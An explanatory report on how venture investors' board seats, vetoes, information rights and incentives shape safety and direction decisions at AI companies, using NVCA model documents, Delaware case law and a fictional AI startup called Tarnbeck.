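# Venture Investors' Control Rights and the Safety and Direction of AI Companies

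## What do venture investors buy, and how is an AI company governed?

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young private companies in return for shares. Most of these companies fail, and a few become enormous. Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon all began as venture-backed startups (Pollman, 2019, *Startup Governance*). Venture money has since helped fund the companies that build the largest AI systems, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude).

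A share gives its owner a claim on the company's profits. It can also carry control rights, which are legal powers to make, block or take part in the company's decisions. Examples are a seat on the board and a veto over a sale of the company. These powers matter more widely at AI companies because the developers themselves say their technology could do great harm. Anthropic has warned that its AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to eight billion people, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). If investors can steer such a company, they have some influence over how much danger everyone else faces. Observers disagree about whether investors can do this, and about whether they push companies toward or away from safety.

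### The fund and its backers

A venture firm invests mostly other people's money. It sets up a fund as a limited partnership and acts as the general partner, choosing the companies and monitoring them. The limited partners (pension funds, endowments, foundations, banks, insurance companies) supply the cash and stay passive. Pollman says a fund usually lasts ten years, sometimes extended by a year or two. The firm earns an annual management fee plus "carried interest", a percentage of the profits.

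Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the fund needs an exit (a sale of the company or a stock-market listing) within its ten-year limit to pay its partners. The firm also wants to raise another fund, which depends partly on this one's record. A founder who wants to keep the company private for fifteen years therefore disagrees with the investors about timing, even if they get along and agree about the product.

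Venture returns follow a power law, meaning that a few very successful companies produce most of a fund's gains. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of twenty companies. Ten fail outright, nine return the original investment and one returns fifty times the investment. The fund collects $295 million on its $100 million, including $250 million from a single company. Without that company, it would have lost more than half its money. Fifty-fold returns are rare, but when Facebook bought WhatsApp, the venture firm Sequoia Capital made about fifty times the $60 million it had invested.

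A startup raises money in rounds (seed, Series A, Series B and so on), usually issuing a new class of shares every twelve to twenty-four months. The main reason for this staged financing is that investors have limited information. Broughman and Wansley explain in *Risk Seeking Governance* that a venture firm knows less about the company's prospects than the founders do before it invests, and afterwards runs the risk that they will manage the company for their private benefit. A small first investment lets the firm see how the company performs before committing more. If progress disappoints, the firm can sit out the next round without needing a vote or veto. This matters to a company that spends faster than it earns, because it must keep finding investors willing to fund it.

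### Common and preferred stock

Founders and employees mostly hold common stock. Venture investors usually buy convertible preferred stock, which carries special rights. If someone buys the company, this stock pays its holders a certain amount first, called the liquidation preference. According to the legal scholar Weiss in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the market standard is a preference equal to the original investment. The holder can either take that sum or convert to common stock and take a proportional share of the sale proceeds.

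Suppose a fund pays $20 million for preferred shares that make up 20 percent of a company. If a buyer later pays $50 million for the company, a 20 percent share would be worth only $10 million, so the fund takes its $20 million preference and leaves $30 million to the common shareholders. If the buyer pays $500 million, the fund converts its shares to common stock and takes $100 million. The two choices pay the fund the same amount at a price of $100 million. Between $20 million and $100 million, the fund receives $20 million whatever the price, and every extra dollar goes to the founders and employees. So the founders may want to hold out for $90 million, while the fund would take $40 million today because it gains nothing by waiting.

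Investors can bargain for more than the standard terms. The payments company Square sold its Series E shares at $15.46 each and promised buyers at least $18.56 a share if it went public. Square listed at $9, so the Series E holders received extra shares.

### Shareholders, directors and officers

Shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive, approves large items in the budget, and initiates the biggest transactions, such as a sale, a listing or an issue of new shares. The officers (the chief executive and other senior managers) run the company from day to day. In a startup the roles overlap. A founder may own common stock, sit on the board and serve as chief executive, and a partner in a venture firm may sit on the board of a company whose shares the firm's fund owns.

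Investors often also negotiate protective provisions, clauses that forbid certain actions without their consent. Ewens and Malenko (2025) stress in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* that these are weaker than control of the board in one respect, because a veto holder can block a sale or a large investment but cannot initiate one. A smaller investor may get only a board observer, who attends meetings but cannot vote.

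Every director owes a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders. A director appointed by a venture investor is also loyal to the fund's limited partners. These loyalties are easy to reconcile while the company grows, but harder when its value falls near or below the total of the liquidation preferences.

Weiss thinks people overstate how much directors' duty to shareholders stops them from spending money on safety. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as most startups are, may take safety into account whenever they can plausibly present it as good for shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them.

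Some AI companies nevertheless chose a legal form with a broader duty. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's for-profit arm became a PBC in October 2025. Apart from the directors' duties, a PBC follows general corporate law, so the public still has no vote on who the directors are. The form is also unusual. Weiss cites a count of 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, against some 50,000 venture investments overall.

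### How control passes from founders to investors

Imagine an AI company called Tarnbeck, with two founders who own all of it at the start.

| After | Founders own | Employees own | Investors own | Board seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed round | 56% | 12% | 32% | 2 founders, 1 investor |
| Series A | 36% | 14% | 50% | 2 founders, 2 investors, 1 independent |
| Series B | 23% | 15% | 62% | 2 founders, 3 investors, 1 independent |

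The company is fictional, but its founders' stakes are close to the medians in Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2025* (2025), which draws on the share records of startups that use Carta's software. Its first two boards match the medians that Ewens and Malenko found for first and second financings.

After the seed round the founders can outvote the investor on the board. After Series A neither side has a majority, and the independent director breaks ties. After Series B the investors hold half the seats. If the independent director sides with the founders, the board deadlocks; otherwise the investors win. Ewens and Malenko count such a board as investor-controlled.

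Their sample covers 7,780 American startups between 2002 and 2017. Founders and other executives controlled the board in nearly half of them at the first financing, but by the fourth, investors controlled it in 62 percent. Tarnbeck's investors gained control a little early by comparison. Fried and Ganor (2006), in *Agency Costs of Venture Capitalist Control in Startups*, pointed out that investor control is unusual, since in most corporations the common shareholders choose the board.

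The ownership columns alone do not show who controls a company. Ewens and Malenko found that boards shifted towards investors from round to round even after accounting for the founders' shrinking stake. The parties negotiate board seats as well as ownership percentages. Walker notes in *Real Startup Ownership Data Founders Employees and Investors* that founders who own less than half have not necessarily lost control to investors, because employees own part of the rest, and that many employees never get a vote because they never exercise their options.

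The pattern also changes over time. Among startups that raised their first venture money in 2003, investors controlled about 60 percent of boards after the second financing, compared with about 25 percent for the 2013 group. Ewens and Malenko link the change to a growing supply of private capital, which gave founders more bargaining power. Their data end before the AI boom, and an average across thousands of software and healthcare startups is a poor guide to the few companies at the frontier of AI.

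### Who invests in AI companies

A venture fund wants a financial return within its term. A strategic investor is a company that invests partly to help its own business. Its aims, according to Weiss, include early access to technology and talent, and new markets for its products. Microsoft, which has reportedly committed more than $13 billion to OpenAI, also obtained licences to OpenAI's technology. Sovereign wealth funds invest a state's money. Pollman writes that they and other large institutions generally used to wait until a startup listed on a stock exchange before investing, but now join late private rounds.

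Mission-driven backers invest partly because of what they hope the company will do for the world. Such backers led Anthropic's first large rounds. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its $124 million Series A in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led its $580 million Series B in 2022. Weiss describes the leaders of these early rounds as known advocates of attention to existential risk. An investor can have several motives, but motives confer no legal power, so a backer who cares about safety but holds non-voting shares has less formal say than an indifferent one with a board seat.

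### Why frontier AI companies are unusual

The sums are far larger than a normal startup raises. When Anthropic raised those two rounds, less than a year apart, the median Series A was $11 million and the median Series B was $23 million, so its rounds were roughly eleven and twenty-five times the median. By the time it filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, it had raised $141 billion, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

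Much of the money goes on computing power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for it at roughly $800 billion, and expects the company to need more. A company that must rent or build data centres on this scale can't easily shrink and carry on after losing an investor, as a software startup often can. Some of its shareholders also sell it computing power. Weiss argues that control over money, computing power or expertise can give a firm significant influence over a startup, whatever formal rights the firm holds.

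Another difference, and the important one for safety, is that an AI company can harm people who have no contract with it, whereas the usual conflicts in a startup are between people who have signed a contract with each other. If an AI system helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients have no shares or veto rights in the company that built it. The founders and investors choose the independent director on a board like Tarnbeck's to settle disputes among themselves, not to represent outsiders. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts how concern about safety led to the unusual structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI. OpenAI put a nonprofit in control of its business, and Anthropic gave the power to elect a majority of its board to a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

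### Safety decisions, direction decisions and three rival claims

A safety decision is a choice to release, delay, restrict, pause or test an AI system because of the harm it might do. If Tarnbeck's engineers found that a new model could break into corporate networks, and the chief executive held it back for three months, that would be a safety decision. A direction decision concerns what the company builds, whom it sells to, how it is structured or who leads it. OpenAI made one when it converted its for-profit arm into a PBC. The two kinds can overlap, since a new chief executive might disagree about the three-month delay. The distinction is still useful because a conversion or sale plainly needs the board's consent, and often the investors', whereas a product release may look like day-to-day management.

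In what Broughman and Wansley call the monitor model, the standard academic account since the 1990s, venture investors keep founders in check through staged financing, preferred stock and, above all, board seats. The model can support the view that investors restrain risk, since a director with that job might well stop a reckless launch. But it concerns danger to the investors' money, which may not be the same as danger to the public.

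The opposite view is that investors encourage risk. A fund that depends on one huge success has reason to favour speed, because a three-month delay means three months of lost growth. Pollman writes in *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that power-law returns can increase the emphasis on rapid growth.

Another possibility is that investors may hardly matter. On this view, the founders of the leading AI companies can choose among so many backers that they concede little, and any remaining outside influence belongs to whoever supplies the computers. These claims are not strictly incompatible, since an investor could fight hard over the price of a sale and press for faster growth, yet never be asked about the release of a model.

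## Can an investor's board seat or veto stop an unsafe release?

An investor's director can stop a release if they learn of the danger in time and persuade enough of the other directors. The usual investor vetoes probably can't, because they cover things like mergers, new shares and debt, not product launches.

The exact answer depends on each company's contracts, but many of those start from the same templates, the *Model Legal Documents*. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the American industry's trade body, publishes these for free and revised them in October 2025. The three relevant documents are the charter (formally the certificate of incorporation), which contains the shareholders' vetoes, the voting agreement, which sets who sits on the board, and the investors' rights agreement, which covers what investors may see and hear. The legal scholar Bartlett notes that a startup's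 charter is public while most of its other financing contracts are not. So an outsider can look up whether an AI company's investors may veto a merger, but usually can't find out what the company has to tell its investors.

In *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates to the Model Legal* (2025), the law firm Foley & Lardner describes the latest revision's changes on investment in instalments, national security, tax and workplace policies. AI comes up only under national security, for example where a company trains models on foreign computers.

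### Electing directors

Under the NVCA's *Voting Agreement* (2025), shareholders promise to vote for directors chosen by specified parties. A named investor picks one for as long as it keeps an agreed stake. Founders and other key shareholders who still work at the company pick another. The chief executive gets a seat automatically, and the other directors jointly choose an outsider with no ties to the company or its investors. These seats are examples, and companies can add or drop them. The investor can replace its own director at any time by written request.

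A director can raise and vote on any subject, including a model release, a training pause or a safety budget, since the board outranks the chief executive on each of them. A majority of directors could, for example, order management to spend $10 million on testing, or to release a model that the chief executive wants to hold back. But an investor with one seat out of five has to win over two other directors to pass such an order.

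### What the vetoes cover

Investors can use protective provisions without a majority on the board. The table combines vetoes from the law firm Baker Donelson's *NVCA Revises Model Forms Post-Moelis Ruling* with wording from two company charters filed in 2020 and 2021, found on the filings database CapEdge. The right-hand column applies them to an AI company.

| The company needs investors' consent to | Safety decisions this might catch |
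|---|---|
| Merge, sell itself or wind up | Closing down because the technology is too dangerous |
| Sell or license substantially all its technology | Publishing its main model for anyone to download |
| Borrow money or pledge its assets | Borrowing to build a data centre for the next model |
| Issue new shares | Raising money for a large training run |
| Create a partly owned subsidiary | Spinning off a testing laboratory with outside shareholders |
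| Change the number of directors | Adding a seat for a safety expert |
| Adopt or change an employee share plan | Giving staff shares for finding dangerous flaws |

The list of vetoes does not include ordinary product launches, training pauses or safety budgets. Investors could use some of the vetoes to block precautions, such as a worried board's attempt to close the company, spin off the laboratory or add the safety expert.

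The clause on technology is the one most likely to provide a veto over a release. The 2020 charter requires consent before the company can "sell, assign, license, encumber or dispose of" substantially all its technology. A company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the model on its own computers, so it has hardly disposed of its technology. But if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) under an open licence, it has arguably licensed its most valuable technology to everybody. The exact wording matters. For example, the clause on subsidiaries in the 2021 charter on CapEdge covers only exclusive licences, so it would not cover an open licence.

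Most of these clauses protect investors from dilution, meaning a shrinking share of the company, or from someone else being paid first. The law firm Paul Hastings explains in *Smarter, Faster, Stronger* that the veto over subsidiaries stops the company from lowering the value of the preferred shares by selling part of a subsidiary to others. The NVCA has also added vetoes as new threats to investors appeared. Its 2020 revision covered issuing cryptocurrencies, according to Crowell & Moring's *Venture Capital Financing Update*. Investors presumably wanted this veto because a company could use cryptocurrencies to sell a stake in its success without issuing shares.

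But the vetoes cover more than dilution and priority. Paul Hastings complains that even moderate borrowing, once a basic business decision, now needs shareholders' approval. The wording doesn't require investors to give a financial reason for refusing. If Tarnbeck, the fictional AI company from the previous section, needed consent for a $200 million data-centre loan, its preferred shareholders could refuse until the founders agreed to delay a release. They could do this only when Tarnbeck wanted to do something that required their consent.

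A veto also can't make a company act. Skipping a safety test or pausing a training run doesn't require investors' consent, so they can't use a veto to make the company run the test or continue the training.

An individual investor may not have a veto, because preferred stockholders usually give or refuse consent by a vote of the whole class. If a safety-minded fund owns 15 percent of that stock and the holders of the other 85 percent agree to a deal, the fund can't block it. Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet* adds that later rounds tend to bring longer lists of vetoes, sometimes with separate votes for different series of preferred stock. A large late investor may therefore be able to block a decision alone.

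According to Built In, an action that breaches a protective provision is void from the start. This is a strong remedy when a company issues shares, since a court can treat the shares as never having existed, but it would do much less about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### Approval by an investor's director

Some contracts give the veto to the directors whom investors elect. In a typical clause from Law Insider's *Matters Requiring Investor Director Approval*, the company may not take certain actions without board approval, which must include a majority of the directors the Series A investors elected. If there is only one such director on a five-person board, that director can block one of these actions even when the other four vote for it.

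Another clause on Law Insider applies to deals between the company and its own directors, officers or affiliates, where insiders might enrich themselves. Investors can bargain for a longer list of decisions that need the director's approval, including spending outside the budget, new lines of business and the hiring or dismissal of senior executives. They could add the release of a model. The director could then veto a release but still couldn't order a test. Unlike a shareholder, a director must vote in line with fiduciary duties to the company.

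Investors can also get a weaker form of control through board committees. *NVCA Updates Model Legal Documents to Address Moelis Ruling* describes an optional charter clause that entitles investors' directors to sit on the board's committees unless they have a conflict of interest. If the board set up a committee to review dangerous models, the clause could let an investor's director join its discussions early.

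### What investors get to know

Under the NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025), larger shareholders receive annual accounts within 180 days of the end of the year and quarterly accounts within 45 days of the end of the quarter. They also receive quarterly figures for the company's shares and options, and the annual budget after the board has approved it. Monthly accounts are optional. This is all financial information, which would not reveal that a model had failed a safety test.

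These shareholders may also visit the company, examine its books and question its officers. But the company doesn't have to create new information for them, so an investor can't require it to run a new test. The company can refuse access to anything it reasonably and in good faith considers a trade secret or confidential, which could easily include a report on how an unreleased model breaks into computer networks. Under the agreement, every investor also waives the right to inspect the company's records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law until the company lists its shares.

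A board observer can ask awkward questions about a release but can't vote on it. The company must invite the observer to all board meetings and provide the same papers that the directors get. However, it can exclude the observer from any discussion that would reveal trade secrets or highly confidential information, or put the company at a competitive disadvantage. The NVCA suggests considering further limits when the observer represents a strategic investor. An observer from a cloud-computing firm that builds its own models might therefore miss the board's discussion of a new model's abilities.

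An investor who discovers a danger can't simply announce it, because the agreement requires investors to keep confidential information secret and use it only to monitor or make decisions about their investment. They may share it with their lawyers and partners, with a likely buyer of their shares who also agrees to secrecy, and with anyone to whom the law requires disclosure. These exceptions don't cover a voluntary warning to a hospital whose network the model could attack, though whistleblower laws may protect some disclosures.

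These rights end just before the company's shares start trading publicly. After that, investors generally have to rely on the information the company publishes.

### Forcing a sale or a buyback

Two other rights can compel action, but neither is aimed at products. A drag-along right forces all shareholders to join a sale of the company once certain groups have approved it. The model voting agreement requires approval from holders of an agreed percentage of the preferred stock, and the parties can also require it from the board and from a majority of the common stock held by founders and others who still work there. Everyone else must then support the sale and not sue over it, subject to conditions such as equal treatment within each class of shares.

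The NVCA's drafters say the purpose is generally not to let investors force a sale by themselves. But if the parties leave out both optional approvals, the preferred shareholders can make everyone sell. The new owner could then release or shelve whatever the old board had held back.

A redemption right lets investors make the company buy back their shares after an agreed date. Baker Donelson notes that parties often delete it. Delaware law generally permits a buyback only if the company would still be solvent afterwards, as the NVCA explained in the 2023 edition of its *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*. An AI company that has spent its cash on chips may have little left for a buyback. If it did pay, it might have to cut both training and testing, and the redemption right would give investors no say in how the cuts were divided.

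### Budgets, new business and the chief executive

Investors who can't veto a release may still be able to affect it through earlier decisions. The model investors' rights agreement requires management to submit an annual budget and business plan to the board, which can revise them. The directors could add money for outside testing or refuse to fund the next training run. Shareholders receive the final budget and plan but don't vote on them. Control of the budget gives the board little power to stop the release of a finished AI model, because the company has already paid to train it.

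A veto over new lines of business would matter if a company that made tutoring software started selling hacking tools. Investors would have to bargain for this veto, since the 2023 model charter allowed the company to carry on any lawful activity. It would do little at a company like Tarnbeck, which already sells AI models, because a more dangerous model for the same customers is hardly a new line of business. A veto over debt is more useful here because it can delay borrowing for the computers the next model needs, but it can't stop the release of a model that is ready now.

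The strongest indirect route is to replace the chief executive, which a majority of the board can do. The model voting agreement then requires shareholders to vote promptly to remove the old chief executive from the board and elect the new one to that seat. If a founder refuses, others named in the agreement can cast the founder's votes after five business days. One dismissal can change two board seats, because a dismissed founder also drops out of the group that picks the founders' director. Members of that group must still work for the company. Directors could use this power to remove a chief executive who ignores safety warnings or one they consider too cautious.

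### A three-month delay at Tarnbeck

After its Series A round, Tarnbeck's board has two founders, two investors and an independent director. One founder is the chief executive. On 1 April the safety team tells her that a model due out on 22 April can break into corporate networks, and asks for a three-month delay. She wants to launch on time.

At first only the safety team and the chief executive know about the problem. The accounts for January to March aren't due to investors until 15 May, more than three weeks after the launch, and they won't cover the problem anyway. An investor could ask the officers about safety before then, but would have to know there was something to ask about. A board observer would learn of the problem only if it reached the board.

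Any director who hears about the request can raise it. Directors also have a stronger legal claim to the company's records than ordinary shareholders. The safety team has no right to address the board, so it needs the chief executive, her co-founder or another director to raise the request for it. A whistleblower policy could give the team another way to reach the board. Foley & Lardner report that the NVCA now encourages companies to adopt one, though it doesn't require them to.

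If the request does reach the board, a motion to delay needs three votes out of five. If the co-founder sides with the chief executive, both investors and the independent director must vote for the delay. If the co-founder supports the safety team instead, any two of those three will be enough. The investors may split if one fears that a hacking scandal would destroy the company while the other worries about a rival's launch in May. Their duties to their own funds can complicate the choice, as can an instalment of investment that depends on the release. Foley & Lardner mention the launch of a "version 2.0" product as a possible condition for the next instalment.

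Suppose the independent director abstains and the others split two against two. The motion to delay fails, and the chief executive launches the model. But if the board had adopted a rule in January that it had to approve the launch of any dangerous model, the same split would have stopped the launch. The two investors could have passed that rule with one more vote, before anyone knew which model would be dangerous. The rule would also have required the chief executive to tell the board what she knew.

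Without such a rule, she may never mention the request. The launch goes ahead on 22 April, and no standard veto applies. When the directors find out, they can dismiss her and order the model offline, which works if it runs only on Tarnbeck's computers. If she has published the weights, they can't get back the copies other people have made.

If the founders want to delay the release and the investors don't, the chief executive can hold it back. The investors would need the independent director's vote to overrule her.

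### Can shareholders bind the board by contract?

An investor who didn't want to depend on board votes could ask for a new veto, which would require the preferred shareholders' consent before Tarnbeck released any model above a stated level of risk. In Delaware, it matters which document contains the clause, because Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law gives the board the power to manage the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise.

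In 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, applied this rule to an agreement in which the investment bank Moelis & Company gave its founder a veto over many board decisions. The court ruled that such broad restrictions were invalid in a private contract, though many of them would have been valid in the company's charter. The ruling worried venture investors, whose contracts often included similar promises. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents* (2024), the NVCA responded by advising investors to put such terms in the charter.

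In *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc.* (2024), the same court refused to treat a separate governance agreement as part of a company's charter. Several provisions in the charter of N-able, a software company, were "subject to" the agreement, and N-able argued that those words made the agreement part of the charter. The court reasoned that changing a charter takes a board decision followed by a shareholder vote. If the parties to a private agreement could rewrite part of the charter themselves, the other shareholders would lose that vote.

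In 2024, Delaware's legislature also added section 122(18) to the state's corporation law. The section allows a company to promise shareholders by contract that it will seek their consent before taking certain actions. An investor in Tarnbeck could therefore try to put the veto over releases in either the company's charter or a contract. A contract would be easier to keep private. A charter clause would need the approval of the board and the shareholders, and anyone could read it to find out whether investors could block a dangerous release.

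## Do venture investors restrain risk or encourage it?

Venture investors restrain some risks and encourage others. They have strong reasons to stop founders from wasting or stealing the company's money, and startups whose founders control the board face more allegations of fraud. But investors also have strong reasons to want a company to gamble on becoming enormous, and releasing an AI model before testing is finished can be such a gamble. The investors in Tarnbeck, the fictional AI company, might therefore never use a veto over dangerous releases if they had one.

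### Investors as monitors

The economist William Sahlman set out the core of the monitoring model in 1990, and other scholars extended it over the next decade or so. As Broughman and Wansley describe it in *Risk Seeking Governance*, the model starts from two problems. Investors lack information about startups before they invest, and founders may misuse the money afterwards. If a venture firm offers good and bad startups the same terms, founders of good startups look for money elsewhere and founders of bad ones accept.

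Investors deal with this partly by offering terms that only confident founders would accept. Founders take low salaries in return for a large stake in the company. They also agree that investors will get their money back first in a sale, which makes sense for the founders only if they expect the company to be worth much more than the amount invested.

Staged financing makes founders careful to promise only what they can deliver. Suppose Tarnbeck has enough money for fourteen months, and its chief executive has promised a working model within twelve. If she misses the date, her investors can refuse to put in more, and other venture firms will want to know why.

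Board seats let investors read the accounts, question the founders and push them back towards the agreed plan. Founders listen to an investor's director partly because that investor will soon decide whether to invest again. Once investors control the board, they can replace the founders.

An investor who monitored Tarnbeck diligently might uncover a serious flaw that its chief executive had hidden to reach a milestone. But the investor would weigh harm to the public only to the extent that it led to lawsuits, lost customers or new laws.

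Investors also seem to monitor less than they used to. They control fewer boards and dismiss founders less often. A mid-1990s study cited by Broughman and Wansley found that 40 percent of founders had lost the chief executive's job within forty months. Among startups that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, the figure was about 15 percent within four years. The samples differ, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Some firms have deliberately given up these powers. Founders Fund, led by the investor Peter Thiel, announced that it would not replace founders, and DST, an early investor in Facebook, decided not to take board seats.

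### Why investors might want more risk

Broughman and Wansley think the monitoring model is wrong about who wants to take risks. Sahlman worried that founders would gamble with the investors' money, and he expected active investors to hold them back. In the risk-seeking model, investors want to gamble and have to persuade the founders to go along.

A venture fund can survive some failures because it owns shares in many companies. Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, published data from one large backer of venture funds. About 6 percent of the investments produced about 60 percent of the returns, and the most successful funds had more losing investments than other funds. The venture firm's pay also encourages risk. The firm typically takes 20 percent of a fund's profits but doesn't share the losses, which fall on the pension funds and endowments that supplied the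 money.

A founder has most of her wealth in one company. Suppose Tarnbeck's chief executive owns shares worth $40 million on paper and little else, and a buyer offers that price. She might well accept, because the first $40 million would change her life more than the next $80 million. Her investors might prefer to refuse the offer for an even chance that the same shares end up worth $120 million or nothing, an average of $60 million.

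Broughman and Wansley illustrate the conflict with a startup that needs $20 million. Its founder can choose a cautious strategy or a bold one. The company may then start well or badly and finish well or badly, and the four combinations are equally likely.

| What happens | Company's value if cautious | Company's value if bold |
|---|---|---|
| Starts badly, finishes badly | $12 million | $0 |
| Starts well, finishes badly | $20 million | $0 |
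| Starts badly, finishes well | $25 million | $50 million |
| Starts well, finishes well | $75 million | $150 million |
| Average | $33 million | $50 million |

If the founder and the investor both hold common stock, a founder who dislikes risk chooses caution because caution always leaves her something. Preferred stock removes her financial reason to be cautious, because the investor gets its $20 million back first. If the company finishes badly, she receives nothing whether she was cautious or bold. If it finishes well, caution leaves $5 million or $55 million for her and the investor to divide, while boldness leaves $30 million or $130 million.

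The example uses participating preferred stock, whose holders get their money back and then share in the rest. With convertible preferred stock, the effect depends on the likely sale price. If Tarnbeck were almost certain to sell for many times what its investors had paid, they would convert to common stock, and the preference would barely affect the chief executive's decision.

Preferred stock makes boldness more attractive than caution, but it doesn't compensate the founder for bearing so much risk. Investors can do that with favours, such as letting her sell some shares early, promising to keep her as chief executive if the company struggles, and, if it fails, arranging a new job for her or a sale to a company that wants to hire her team.

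In the example, the founder sells some of her shares for $2 million after a good start. Her average payout stays at $30 million, but she is now sure of getting $2 million if the company starts well. For a founder as risk-averse as Broughman and Wansley assume, the early sale raises the deal's total value from the equivalent of a guaranteed $14.7 million to $17.2 million. That includes $2 million for the pleasure of running her own company. Investors can't easily write these favours into a contract, so founders rely on a venture firm's reputation for granting them.

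In return, the investors hope for very fast growth. Broughman and Wansley's examples of risky strategies include launching unfinished products, neglecting legal compliance, and selling an illegal product in the hope that its popularity will change the law. In *Risk-Seeking Corporate Governance*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they write that people outside the bargain may have to bear risks they never agreed to. Some of these people are employees, and Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Have Venture Capitalists Become So Founder-Friendly?* points out that employees who own shares have few ways to protect themselves from an aggressive strategy.

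Close monitoring doesn't remove the incentive to gamble, and a director who checks spending carefully may still want an early launch. In the worked example, a monitoring investor also buys preferred stock, and the founder still chooses the bold strategy. The monitoring investor behaves differently only after a bad start, when it might replace the founder and raise the company's value by 10 percent.

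Investors may also monitor less for other reasons. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, thinks firms fear losing the next big company if their oversight is strict. Broughman and Wansley reply that firms competing for a startup could simply pay more for its shares. In their model, though, a higher price leaves the founder with a bigger stake and therefore more risk, so favours can be a better way to win her over. Another explanation is that cheap cloud computing cut the cost of starting a software company, which led venture firms to make many small investments and give each one little attention.

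Which explanation is right matters for safety, because investors who don't pay attention leave the launch date to the founder, whereas risk-seeking investors press for an earlier one. Investors don't have to persuade a founder who is already eager to take risks. The decline in board control and dismissals fits both explanations, so it can't show which is right. Pollman also notes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that only some venture firms have become friendlier to founders.

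### What a fast launch is worth to a fund

Suppose Tarnbeck can test a new model for three months or launch it now. If it tests, it has a 10 percent chance of returning 20 times the fund's investment. If it launches now, it beats a rival to the market and the chance rises to 14 percent. Either way, if it doesn't achieve that return, the fund gets nothing back. For every dollar invested, the fund can expect $2.00 if Tarnbeck tests first and $2.80 if it launches now.

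Suppose the fast launch also has a 5 percent chance of causing $100 of harm to outsiders for every dollar invested. The expected harm is $5, while the fund's expected gain from speed is 80 cents. The fund still prefers the fast launch because it can lose at most the dollar it invested. It would have to bear 16 percent of the harm to cancel out its expected gain.

Whether the fund has its own reasons to be careful depends on what else the accident destroys.

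| If an accident happens | Fast launch returns | Cautious launch returns | Fund prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund loses nothing | $2.80 | $2.00 | Fast |
| Tarnbeck becomes worthless, and accidents are equally likely whether or not it succeeds | $2.66 | $2.00 | Fast |
| Tarnbeck becomes worthless, and accidents happen only if it succeeds | $1.80 | $2.00 | Cautious |
| Tarnbeck survives, but the fund's nine other AI companies become worthless | $1.90 | $2.00 | Cautious |

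Even if an accident would destroy Tarnbeck, caution isn't necessarily more profitable. If accidents are equally likely whether or not Tarnbeck would otherwise succeed, most of them destroy a company that was going to fail anyway. But a model with millions of users can do more damage than one that nobody uses, so these accidents may be more likely when Tarnbeck would otherwise succeed. If they happen only then, they cut its chance of success from 14% to 9%. Caution is more profitable once accidents cut that chance below 10%.

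Owning many companies usually makes a fund more willing to gamble, but it can make the fund more cautious if one disaster would hurt them all. In the last row, the fund has put a dollar into each of nine other AI companies and expects $2 back from each. A disaster at Tarnbeck leads to a ban that makes those nine companies worthless. A 5 percent chance of losing $18 costs the fund 90 cents on average, more than the 80 cents it gains from speed. If the ban only halved the companies' value, the fund would still gain from the fast launch.

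A fund that sells its shares before an accident avoids the loss, unless the buyer notices the danger and pays less for them. An investor who plans to sell next year therefore has less reason to worry about a flaw that might take three years to cause harm.

So far the chief executive has no financial reason to disagree with the fund, because speed improves her chance of success too. But if caution also brought a 30 percent chance of selling Tarnbeck for twice the investment, the cautious launch would return $2.60 on average. The fund would still prefer speed, which returns $2.80. The chief executive, however, would be choosing between a 40 percent chance of at least a decent payout and a 14 percent chance of a huge one, and she might want to wait. The risk-seeking model predicts that investors will then offer to buy some of her shares.

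All these probabilities are invented. An investor who thought testing would lower Tarnbeck's chances by only one percentage point, for example, would gain just 20 cents from speed and would need much less reason to wait.

### Do involved investors make a difference?

Kaplan and Strömberg's 2003 study of venture contracts covered 213 investments, 79.8 percent of which used convertible preferred stock, according to *Risk Seeking Governance*. This fits either theory, since Sahlman would say that the preference discourages founders who doubt their own company, while Broughman and Wansley would say that it encourages founders to take risks. The contracts show what the two sides agreed to, not how they behaved afterwards.

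To learn whether investors change a company's behaviour, researchers have to separate the investors' influence from their skill at picking good companies. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend (2016) did this in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* by studying new airline routes that made it quicker for venture firms to visit companies they already owned shares in. The firms had chosen these companies before the routes existed, so any improvement afterwards couldn't come from choosing better companies.

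Bernstein and colleagues studied 22,986 American companies between 1977 and 2006, and found 1,131 investor-company pairs that gained a faster flight route. The new routes saved an average of 126 minutes on a return trip, which could allow an investor to fly home the same day. The companies then produced 3.1 percent more patents, and other inventors cited each patent 5.8 percent more often. The probability of a successful exit, meaning a stock-market listing or a substantial sale, rose by 1.4 percent.

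A booming city might attract both airlines and inventors, so the researchers compared companies in the same city and year. The improvement came mainly from faster journeys for the lead investor, who usually does most of the monitoring. In the researchers' survey of 306 venture investors, almost 90 percent agreed that they would visit a company more often if they could fly direct.

This is good evidence that involved investors affect what a company achieves, but it has little to do with danger, because the researchers counted patents, citations and exits rather than injuries, hacked computers or dishonest sales. An AI company whose investors visited more often might test its models more carefully, or it might build dangerous ones sooner.

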